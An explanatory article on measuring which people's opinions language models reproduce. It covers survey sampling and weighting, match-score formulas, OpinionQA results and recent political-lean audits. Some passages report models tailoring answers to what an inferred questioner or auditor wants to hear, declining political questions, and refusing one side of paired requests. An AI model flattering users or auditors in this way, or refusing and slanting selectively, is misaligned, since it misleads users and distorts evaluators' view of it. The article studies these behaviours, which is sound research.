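# Which humans' opinions and values language models reproduce

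## How models come to answer opinion questions, and how surveys measure people

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. People ask these chatbots about facts, but also about abortion, immigration, religion and how to bring up children. On such questions, a model's answers usually resemble some people's more than others'. Researchers measure the resemblance by giving models questions from public opinion surveys and comparing the results with people's answers. The findings matter because a very large number of people read chatbots' answers every day. They are also relevant to whether models could stand in for human survey respondents, which researchers call silicon sampling, and whether an AI could learn "human values" from human data.

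It is hard to predict whose views a model will reproduce, because so many people influence it. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) lists the internet users who wrote the training text, the crowdworkers who rated the model's answers, and the model's designers. Each group influences the model at a different stage of training.

### From predicting text to answering questions

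Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They collect an enormous body of writing, mostly from the internet, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable, and the process repeats for the token after that.

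Pretraining doesn't require a model to give opinions, but people's writing is full of them, and predicting it well depends on learning who tends to write what. A sentence that begins "Gun laws in this country are far too" is likely to end differently on a hunting forum than on a city newspaper's letters page. A pretrained model therefore learns many viewpoints, and the preceding text affects which one its output expresses.

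People who write on the internet are not representative of humanity. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues point out that people outside rich Western countries are less likely to be literate, to be online, and to produce text that AI companies can easily collect. English is also heavily over-represented in language technology.

A model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as many web pages do. Developers therefore add feedback training, in which people or other models rate answers and the developers adjust the model to make the better-rated kinds of answer more likely. Raters' outlook matters even if they never see a question about politics, because they reward a tone, a degree of caution and a sense of what is offensive. Atari and colleagues note that societies differ a good deal over what counts as harmful.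 Santurkar and colleagues tested models with and without feedback training, and comparing the two gives a first clue to which training stage introduces a skew.

Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and conduct that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses the document in training and says it "directly shapes" Claude's behavior, but acknowledges that the behavior may fall short of it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly describes how the company wants the models behind ChatGPT and its other products to behave.

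The constitution lists "balanced perspectives on controversial topics" among Claude's default behaviors, which apply when nobody has given it specific instructions. A business that builds a product on Claude can turn this default off, for instance to produce one-sided material for debate practice. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions*, Anthropic also steers political replies through system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, and through training that rewards what the company regards as neutral answers. So when a current chatbot declines to take a side on abortion, the reason may be company policy rather than anything the model learned from the internet.

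### Reading an answer from a model

Survey questions suit this research because they come with a fixed list of answers. A researcher can give a model the question with the options labeled A to D, then check which letter follows. There are two ways to check this.

One is to read the probabilities directly. Santurkar and colleagues looked at the probability that a model gave to each option's letter as the next token, ignored every other possible continuation, and rescaled the rest so that they added up to 1:

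share of A = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D)]

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to A, 0.15 to B, 0.04 to C and 0.01 to D. It assigns another 0.10 to option E, "Refused", and the remaining 0.40 to words that are not options. Rescaling the four substantive answers to total 100% gives 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, which is the model's opinion distribution on the question. Santurkar and colleagues measure refusal separately, as E's share of the probability on all five options, which here is 0.10 out of 0.60, or about 17%. A weakness of this method is that the final figures do not show how much probability went to words that are not options, which here is 40%.

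The other way is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer. A model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs can give different answers. Atari and colleagues collected 1,000 responses to each question to resemble the size of a national survey sample. Repeated sampling works even when a company does not reveal the probabilities, and it can handle answers several sentences long.

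Either way, the result looks like a survey result but arises differently. When 60% of a human sample chooses A, the other 40% are different people who disagree. A model that gives A 60% of the time has produced all the answers itself, and the spread reflects how its probability is distributed across the answer letters.

For the same reason, "a model's opinion" and similar phrases are shorthand here for the answers a model gives, which does not imply that it believes anything. Santurkar and colleagues use "LM opinions" the same way, because they think language models (LMs) do not hold opinions of their own but reflect those of the people involved in making them.

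### What a good survey does

Figures for human opinion are also estimates, and their quality depends on how the pollster found the respondents. A probability survey selects people at random, whereas an online poll open to anyone describes only the people who chose to take it. *The American Trends Panel*, from the polling and research organization Pew Research Center, describes how Pew recruits a standing panel of roughly 10,000 American adults. Pew draws random addresses from the US Postal Service's list of residences and asks the adult with the next birthday in each household to take a survey. The survey ends with an invitation to the panel, which is the only way to join. Members who do not want to answer online can answer by telephone, so the panel can include people without internet access.

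Each respondent then gets the same questions in the same words. Small changes in phrasing can move answers by several points, so fixed wording makes a difference between two groups more likely to reflect the people than the question. It also lets a researcher later ask a model exactly the same question.

A random sample does not match the country exactly, because many of the people selected never reply. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports how many people remained at each stage of a survey from August 2026. Of the people Pew approached, 12% answered the recruitment survey. Of those it then invited to the panel, 74% agreed to join, and 40% of those who joined were still active when the survey began. Of the members sampled for this survey, 92% completed it. Multiplied together, these figures give a cumulative response rate of about 3%.

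Pollsters correct for the gaps by weighting, which means counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. If 60 of 100 respondents have a university degree, but only 40% of the country's people do, each graduate gets a weight of 40/60, or about 0.67, and each non-graduate gets a weight of 60/40, or 1.5. If 70% of the graduates and 40% of the non-graduates favor a policy, the raw result is 58% in favor and the weighted result is 52%. Pew weights by many characteristics together, including age, education, race, region, religion, party and vote in the last presidential election, and trims the most extreme weights. The weighted share of people who choose an answer is the sum of their weights divided by the sum of all respondents' weights. Santurkar and colleagues compute their human opinion distributions this way.

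Weighting makes the sample resemble the population on the characteristics that the pollster adjusts for. The weighted results, and any work that uses them, still depend on the assumption that people who answered think much like people with the same characteristics who did not. That is a substantial assumption when the cumulative response rate is 3%, although adjusting for past votes guards against some of its more obvious political failures.

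A survey also records who each respondent is, so researchers can work out results by group, but these are less precise than results for the full sample. In the August 2026 survey, the margin of sampling error was 1.6 percentage points for all 5,166 respondents, but 7.5 points for the 252 people born in 2001 or later. If 60% of those young adults agreed with a statement, the true figure could plausibly be from about 52% to 68%. This alone is reason for some suspicion of a claim that a model is slightly closer to one small group than to another. Pew adds that question wording and practical difficulties can introduce errors that the margin does not cover.

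### The surveys behind the comparisons

Most research on models draws on a handful of surveys. Many of the questions about American politics and social life come from Pew's American Trends Panel.

The American National Election Studies (ANES) concentrate on voting and interview the same people before and after a presidential election. In ANES's *2024 Time Series Study*, 5,521 people completed the first interview and 4,964 completed the second. The General Social Survey has tracked American attitudes on topics such as crime, morality and civil liberties since 1972. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, runs the survey. According to NORC's *About the GSS*, some of the questions come from earlier surveys and allow comparisons over as much as 80 years. That long record is useful when a model has learned from text written at many different times.

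The World Values Survey is the usual source for comparisons between countries. It has run in waves since 1981 and has reached over 120 countries with almost 90% of the world's population, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*; the eighth wave began in 2024. Interviewers mostly question people in person. The national surveys share a questionnaire, but it has to be translated into many languages, so fixed wording does less to ensure that everyone answers the same question than it does within one country.

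The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used these data to draw a cultural map, which places each country on two axes. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the first axis runs from traditional to secular values and measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and indicates how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. *Cultural values*, a study of self-reported health across countries, associates survival values with a concern for economic and physical security and with low trust in others. It also notes that the two scores come from a factor analysis of only ten survey items. Factor analysis looks for a few common dimensions behind many related answers. A model's position beside Sweden on the map therefore shows only that its answers to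 ten questions resemble Swedish answers.

People also tend to judge one direction on the map as better. The World Values Survey describes the movement of richer and better-educated populations towards the secular, self-expressive corner as an "emancipatory moral progression". The movement is a descriptive finding, but calling it progress is a claim about what people ought to value, which positions on the map cannot establish.

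### Where the term WEIRD comes from

Much of the research on models and countries uses the label WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. The term comes from a critique of psychology, *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010). The paper cited an analysis of leading journals in six branches of the field, which found that 96% of the people studied came from Western industrialized countries, home to 12% of the world's population. Many of the subjects were undergraduates taking psychology courses.

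To see whether results from narrow samples hold for people elsewhere, Henrich and colleagues reviewed studies that had run comparable tests in different societies, on subjects from visual illusions to fairness and moral reasoning. They found that WEIRD people were often at the extreme end of the range, and urged journal reviewers to ask "Which people?" whenever a paper makes a claim about "people". Atari and colleagues asked the same question about claims that language models perform like "humans".

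The WEIRD critique is narrower than its later use. Henrich and colleagues did not deny that humans share a common psychology, and they expected a full accounting to find many similarities. In *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, Baumard and Sperber (2010) argued that people in different societies may play economic games differently because they interpret the situation differently, with no deep psychological difference behind it. Henrich and colleagues also left personal values out of their review because researchers already expected those to vary. The evidence that countries differ in values comes from projects like the World Values Survey. When applied to a model's opinions, WEIRD is mainly a coarse label for a set of countries. American Democrats and Republicans both live in a WEIRD society, so a model's opinions can be thoroughly WEIRD and still be far from those of half the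 country.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Whose values does this model have?" can mean at least three things, and evidence on one does not settle the others.

The question of whose opinions a model reproduces can be about its default answers, which it gives when it isn't asked to speak for a particular person, group or country. These are the answers most users see, and the ones company guidelines affect most directly.

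The question can also be how well a model speaks for a group when told to. Santurkar and colleagues put the group membership into the prompt in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short self-description, and as an instruction to pretend to be, say, a Democrat. This tests something closer to the model's knowledge of the group than to its default opinions. By default, a model could give bland, balanced answers and still imitate conservative churchgoers well when asked, or it could lean clearly to one side and produce only caricatures of everyone else.

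It can also be a question about the values that show in advice. Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad while her parents are growing frail. Any useful reply has to give some weight to her career and some to her duties as a daughter, even though she has offered no answer options and has not asked for an opinion on the family. A model that avoids taking sides on abortion may still lean the same way in thousands of conversations like this one. Here too, a company may have written down a preference. Askell and colleagues want Claude both to respect a user's right to make decisions about her own life and to attend to her long-term wellbeing. Countries differ widely on individual autonomy in planning one's life, which is also what the self-expression end of the cultural map measures, though many readers will find this guidance uncontroversial.

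## What it means for a model to match a population

Researchers need a rule that turns two opinion distributions into one number before they can say that a model's answers resemble those of Americans or Swedes. Santurkar and colleagues call their number "alignment", but that word usually refers to whether an AI system pursues the aims its makers intended, so "match score" is a less confusing name. The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the two distributions are identical.

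Representativeness is the average match score between a model's default answers and those of a stated population, over a stated set of questions. A figure means little without both the population and the questions, because the same model can score differently for all American adults and for Americans over 65, and either score can change if questions about guns replace questions about family life. To measure steerability, researchers compute the same score after telling the model which group to answer as.

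### How the match score works

The score starts from the 1-Wasserstein distance between two distributions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines this by multiplying each amount of probability moved by the distance it travels, then taking the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. On a survey question, neighboring options are a distance of 1 apart.

Suppose a question about a new law offers four options: strongly support, somewhat support, somewhat oppose and strongly oppose. People choose them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model chooses them 90%, 10%, 0% and 0% of the time. To make the model's distribution match the people's, 50% of the total probability has to move from the first option to the second, 30% from the second to the third, and 10% from the third to the fourth. The distance between the two distributions is the sum of these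 moves, 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9.

With N options, the distance can be at most N − 1, which happens when one distribution puts everything on the first option and the other puts everything on the last. Santurkar and colleagues divide by this maximum, subtract the result from 1, and average over the questions:

match score = average of [1 − distance / (N − 1)]

In the example, the score is 1 − 0.9/3 = 0.70.

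The order of the options matters because some wrong answers are closer to the population's answer than others. If everyone in a country strongly supports the law, a model that always answers "somewhat support" scores 0.67, while one that always answers "strongly oppose" scores 0. Total variation distance, a simpler measure that *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports alongside Wasserstein distance, gives both models the worst possible score.

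Using the order of the answer options requires some assumptions. The formula treats all steps between adjacent options as equal, although moving from "somewhat support" to "somewhat oppose" changes sides and moving from "strongly" to "somewhat" does not. Surveys also tend to print options such as "Neither" or "About the same" last, so Santurkar and colleagues move them to the middle of the scale before measuring distance. Some questions have options with no order, such as those that ask which of several problems is the most serious. Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, object to Wasserstein distance for this reason.

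### The measure used for comparing countries

The best-known comparison between countries uses a measure that ignores order. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, score a model against each country as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, averaged over questions. To find this distance between distributions P and Q, one first takes their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2, and then works out how far each of them is from it:

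Jensen-Shannon distance = √[½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)]

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P, M), is the sum over all options of p × log₂(p/m), where p and m are the shares that P and M give to the option. It is large when answers that are common in P are rare in M. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. The Jensen-Shannon distance is the same in either order and stays between 0 and 1, which is why *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) prefers it.

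Durmus and colleagues note that their method would work with any measure of similarity. The choice of measure does affect the scores, however. The model that answers 90/10/0/0 gets 0.70 on the match score but only 0.49 on the Jensen-Shannon version. Scores from different studies can therefore be compared only if the studies used the same measure. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) applies the match score to countries because it accounts for the order of the answers. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and Jensen-Shannon distance for the rest. This last approach seems the most sensible because it fits the measure to the question.

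### Why a high score can mean little

A second model gives each of the four options 25%, as if it were picking at random. To turn its answers into the people's 40/30/20/10, 15% of the probability must move from the second option to the first, 20% from the third to the second, and 15% from the fourth to the third. The distance is 0.5 and the match score is 0.83. The second model favors no option, yet it scores higher than the first, which shares the public's most common answer.

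Scores also cluster near the top. A model that always answered "strongly oppose" would be as wrong as possible about this public but would still score 0.33, because some people hold that view or one close to it. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 Americans answered a five-option question on whether vaccines are safe. About 30% of these people were neutral or disagreed. GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would agree, but its Wasserstein distance of 0.67 still converts to a match score of 0.83.

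This generosity can distort rankings of groups. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey and averaged each model's answers over different orderings of the options. All the models' answers were closer to an even spread than to the American population's answers. Even GPT-4, the closest to people, was nearer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions. This is perhaps unsurprising, because the questions ask about matters such as sex and health insurance, on which a model has no true answer. But on the opinion surveys that Santurkar and Durmus had used, models also tended to score highest with whichever groups had the most evenly divided answers. A group can thus top a ranking because its members disagree. Three of the most heavily trained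 models broke this pattern when the options stayed in their original order, so it may be weaker in current models.

One remedy is to build the even spread into the score. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the two distributions' shares:

score = 100 × [1 − (distance from people to model) / (distance from people to an even spread)]

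A perfect match scores 100 and an even spread scores 0. In the running example, the people are 0.2 from an even spread and 0.5 from the 90/10/0/0 model, so that model's respectable-looking 0.70 becomes −150. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by an average over each dataset, since the formula would otherwise divide by zero when people are evenly split. The best of their 45 models scored 40.8, and ten scored below 0.

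Hong and colleagues instead test whether the model's answers and the people's could plausibly be samples from the same distribution. This avoids having to decide what counts as a high score. But with enough answers, such a test will detect differences too small to matter, so it shows that a mismatch exists without showing how large it is. Comparing groups of people with each other is often more informative. If a model's score with Americans is about the same as Britons' score with Americans, readers can judge the gap for themselves.

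### Two parties that disagree

A model cannot fully match two groups with different opinions, and the match score shows the limit on how closely it can match both. Imagine a country with two equally large parties. Members of the Yellow party answer the question about the law 70/20/10/0, and members of the Purple party answer 0/10/20/70. The distance between the two parties' answers is 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.2, so their match score is 1 − 2.2/3, or 0.27. The public as a whole answers 35/15/15/35.

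| Model's answers | Match with Yellow | Match with Purple | Match with the whole public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/20/10/0 (sides with Yellow) | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 35/15/15/35 (copies the public) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 25/25/25/25 (even spread) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| 0/50/50/0 (only moderate answers) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

In every row, the two party scores add up to 1.27 (before rounding), which is the highest total any model can reach. Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the model's distances from Yellow and Purple add up to at least the distance between the two parties, which is 2.2, or 0.73 after division by 3. The model's two scores therefore add up to at most 2 − 0.73 = 1.27. Likewise, when scores are averaged over many questions, a model's two averages add up to at most 1 plus the parties' average match with each other.

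A model that sides wholly with one party gets the same total as one that copies the whole public, so the total gives no reason to prefer either. The party scores also do not distinguish a model that copies the public from one that gives only moderate answers, although 70% of this public holds a strong view. Weighting the scores by party size favors a model that sides with the larger party. If 60% of people are in the Yellow party, a model that sides with Yellow averages 0.71 and one that copies the public averages 0.65.

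Part of this comes from the measure. On the Jensen-Shannon version, siding with Yellow gives a total of 1.15 and copying the public gives 1.05, so the tie is broken in favor of partisanship. Copying the public scores higher if we measure representativeness of the whole public (last column) or count only the party the model matches worse. Choosing among these measures means deciding whom a model should resemble, and someone has to answer that normative question before the descriptive scores can rank the models.

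### Averages, common answers, spreads and patterns

Studies also differ in what a model has to match. The loosest requirement is to match the average answer. If the options are numbered 1 to 4, the last three models in the table all average 2.5, as the public does. Studies that place models on the cultural map use averages, since a country's position there summarizes its people's typical answers. A model can match the average and still get the spread of answers very wrong. In Huang and Lee's vaccine question, the average of Gemini 3 Flash's predictions was within 0.05 of the true one on a five-point scale. But the model put 63% of people in a single category and only 1% in the neutral one, which 26% had chosen.

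Other studies record one answer per question from the model and count how often it matches the population's most common answer. The 90/10/0/0 model passes this test and the evenly spread model does not, so they rank in the opposite order from their match scores. Santurkar and colleagues use the most common answer as a second check, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one option may have learned what most of a group thinks but not what the rest think.

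The match score and the Jensen-Shannon distance are stricter, because they compare the whole spread of answers. They are the main tools for determining which Americans and which countries a model's default answers resemble. Some researchers measure variety separately, because a frequent complaint about simulated respondents is flattening, the loss of variety within a group. On the vaccine question, GPT-5.4-mini's predictions had about a quarter of the real variance, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's had 1.6 times the real variance. Political questionnaires with a scoring key, such as the Political Compass, assign a model a position without comparing it to any population.

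In silicon sampling, each simulated person answers many questions, so the combinations of answers must match the population too. Suppose half a country favors both gun control and abortion rights and the other half opposes both. A model that picks each answer by coin flip matches the country perfectly on each question, yet half of its simulated people combine views that nobody in the country combines. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) therefore call matching one question at a time "a low bar for success" in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*.

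Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, found that a model can come close to a population's average answers without reproducing how people's answers to different questions correlate. He treated each conversation with a model as one respondent and calculated the correlation between answers to every pair of questions. In one setup, a small Mistral model's average answers were about as close to Americans' as those of some Western countries are to each other. But its pattern of correlations was 1.62 away from the American pattern on his scale, while no two of the human populations he compared were more than 0.95 apart. The model's answers were too strongly correlated, as if each respondent were following a rigid ideology. All four models he tested were small, so the size of the gap may not be the same for larger ones.

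Even correlations can fail to show whether a model matches individual people. Williams and colleagues calculate theirs from the average answers of groups such as Germans or conservatives. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) prove in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* that shuffling answers among the members of each group leaves this correlation unchanged, even though it scrambles every member's opinions. They therefore compare complete sets of answers, using a measure they call the respondent coverage gap.

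Digital twins stand for particular people, so they have to meet a different test, which is whether each twin answers as its own original did. Passing that test does not guarantee a realistic population. When Huang and Lee rewrote their prompts in the style of a formal survey record, Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions about federal oversight of vaccine safety agreed better with individuals' answers on the study's main measure, but the overall distribution of predictions moved further from the real one.

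## Which Americans the models resemble

Santurkar and colleagues devised the match score to compare language models with Americans, and much of the later research on models' politics builds on their March 2023 study. They compiled OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 of Pew's American Trends Panel surveys, on subjects such as guns, abortion, health and privacy. Pew's data showed how the public as a whole had answered, and how 60 groups within it had, such as Democrats, Mormons and people with incomes of $100,000 or more.

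They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four had only been pretrained, and five had also been trained on feedback. All nine were replaced long ago, so their scores are no guide to current chatbots, but the scores are the starting point for research on newer models.

### What OpinionQA found

None of the models matched the public well. For scale, Santurkar and colleagues also compared groups of people with each other. Averaged over all the questions, most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public than any model was, although the groups have an advantage because their members are part of the public.

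The models with only pretraining most closely matched the opinions of moderates and people on low incomes. OpenAI's two newest models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, most closely matched those of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. The table compares text-davinci-003 with davinci, an OpenAI model that had only pretraining.

| Match score with | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Difference |
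|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative people | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservatives | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal people | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Incomes under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Incomes of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

davinci matches the two ends of the political spectrum almost equally well, while text-davinci-003 scores 0.05 higher with very liberal people than with very conservative ones. But text-davinci-003 matches even very liberal people worse than davinci does. It is further from every group in the table, and the shift towards liberals consists of having lost less ground with them.

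The main reason is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. No group of people is that unanimous, so its match score is lower with every group. When Santurkar and colleagues instead compared the models with each group's most common answers, text-davinci-003 came close to liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, which reflects the majority view among Democrats but omits the dissent. Santurkar and colleagues describe such answers as close to a caricature of the group.

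Feedback training did not have this effect on every model. AI21's feedback-trained model scored 0.778 with very conservative people and 0.782 with very liberal ones, much like the models without feedback training.

All nine models were a poor match for some groups, including people aged 65 or over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services. The poor match for older people may be partly because almost none of the raters described in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, were over 65.

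Telling the models which group to speak for helped only modestly. Santurkar and colleagues chose 500 contentious questions and 22 groups, tried three kinds of prompt, and kept the one that worked best on each question. Most models moved closer to the group in the prompt, but the gain was usually about the same for every group, so a model that matched one group better than another by default still did so when prompted.

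The group a model most resembled also varied by subject. text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were liberal overall but closest to conservatives on religion. Santurkar and colleagues found that the group a model matched best overall was also its best match on between 39% and 62% of topics, depending on the model.

### Lean, slant, refusal and error

These results concern political lean, the tendency of a model's default answers to be closer to those of one party's supporters than to the other's. Researchers can measure lean without deciding which party is right. "Political bias" can also refer to slanted wording, lopsided refusals or factual errors, and each needs its own test.

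Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the best case for gun control and then for the best case against it. Without taking a position of its own, the chatbot can still slant its wording by writing one case with conviction and filling the other with caveats. It may also write one case and refuse to write the other.

Factual errors are a separate problem from political bias, since a wrong polling date can harm voters of any party. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a test by Forum AI, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok made at least one factual error in nearly 36% of their answers about elections. Forum AI recorded bias separately. When answers were biased, Grok's mostly leaned right and the other three chatbots' leaned left.

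Refusing to answer political questions can also hide a model's political lean. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, and Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered similar questions, and its answers were well to the left.

### Newer models and the person asking

In the closest thing to a rerun of OpinionQA, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026, *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*) gave 1,540 of Pew's questions to six models in April 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the same distance measure as Santurkar and colleagues and counted how often a model's answer was closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. Depending on the model, this happened on 57% to 63% of all the questions and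 on 75% to 82% of the 293 that divide the parties most. All six models also came out on the left on the Political Compass and on a Pew quiz that sorts people into political types.

The first figure is lower than talk of "left-wing AI" might suggest. A model that picked a party at random on each question would score about 50%. The parties do not differ much on most survey questions, and the lean is pronounced only on those where they do. The human answers date from 2017 to 2021, so the comparison is with the parties of that period.

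Törnberg and Schimmel then added a sentence to the 500 most partisan questions, in which the person asking claims to be a conservative Republican and asks for the model's view. The share of answers closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose only to 85–93%.

The researchers think the models already assume a left-leaning questioner. To check, they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. When given no information about the questioner, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a self-declared progressive and 19% for a self-declared conservative. When asked who the questioner probably was, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies.

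This is good evidence that a political questionnaire does not measure a fixed position, but weaker evidence that the lean is flattery of academics. A model might name the Democratic answer as the one the asker wants because it would give that answer anyway. A stronger reason to doubt the flattery explanation is that when the asker claimed to be an "ordinary American" or a retiree, the answers moved away from Democrats less than a tenth as far as they did for a conservative Republican. Most people who ask a chatbot about taxes do not state their party first, and they would probably still get answers that lean Democratic.

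### What American readers notice

A model may respond quite differently to an ordinary question than to a multiple-choice survey. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant*, therefore had people judge full replies. They asked 24 models questions on 30 political topics and collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans, who compared the replies in pairs. The respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left.

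*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that readers saw a left lean in nearly all the models on 18 of the 30 questions. Readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. Models from Elon Musk's xAI came second, although the company advertises its output as unbiased. When the models were prompted to take a neutral stance, readers found the replies more balanced, and Republicans reported slightly more interest in using the models.

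In *The Washington Post*'s *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put the same questions to six newer models. He limited each reply to 30 words and noted whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its replies. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports figures of 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always gave both sides. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its replies.

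Much of this depends on the instructions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a rerun of the test on two of the models. With Schaul's instructions, the results were similar to his. The post's author then removed the word limit, and after that the remaining instructions, which included writing at a ninth-grade level and not giving "the essay" a title. Finally, the author dropped questions on which one side is a fringe view, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. A question stayed only if at least 30% of Democrats supported the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans supported the right-leaning one.

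| Replies with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Schaul's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun with no word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Rerun with no instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Rerun with no instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The last row is closer to what users see, since few people ask for 30-word answers. The first row is also useful because a model with room for only one argument has to choose, and GPT-5.5 nearly always chose the one on the left.

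A reply can mention both sides and still favor one, so the author rescored the final set of replies for any preference. By this standard, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's replies favored the left at least slightly, compared with 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's. Most of the left-of-center replies were mild, and the author rated only 10.5% of GPT-5.5's as solidly left. The rerun therefore refutes the claim that chatbots present only one side, but supports the finding that they lean left, at least for GPT-5.5.

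Two AI models did this scoring, with some checks by the author. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models frequently classify neutral news articles as left-leaning, so the scores may overstate left-wing bias.

### The companies' own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their chatbots for political bias. Their published tests check whether the chatbots behave as the companies intend, but don't compare the answers with public opinion.

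OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. The five questions on each topic range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, grades the replies from 0 to 1, where lower is better, based on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

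The worst bias scores for two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias, charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions produced the most. OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Because that total includes replies such as recipes and computer code, it does not give the rate among replies about politics.

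Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests instead, such as one for an essay supporting Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay supporting Republican healthcare policy. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task. A pair counts as even-handed if the two replies are similarly deep, engaged and well supported. A separate measure records how often the model refuses.

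| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Some features of the comparison favor Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, and the Claude models ran with Anthropic's system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic found that such prompts can make an appreciable difference. The choice of grader seems to matter less, since GPT-5's verdicts on even-handedness matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise.

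Stricter grading rules produce much lower scores. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also uses paired requests, but its grader looks for 38 techniques that can tilt a reply, such as holding one side to a higher standard of proof. In the paper's leading example, GPT-5.5 answers a request to criticize Christianity with a long list of harms, but when given the same request about Islam, it refuses to make a "blanket attack" and then offers some careful criticism of particular laws and movements.

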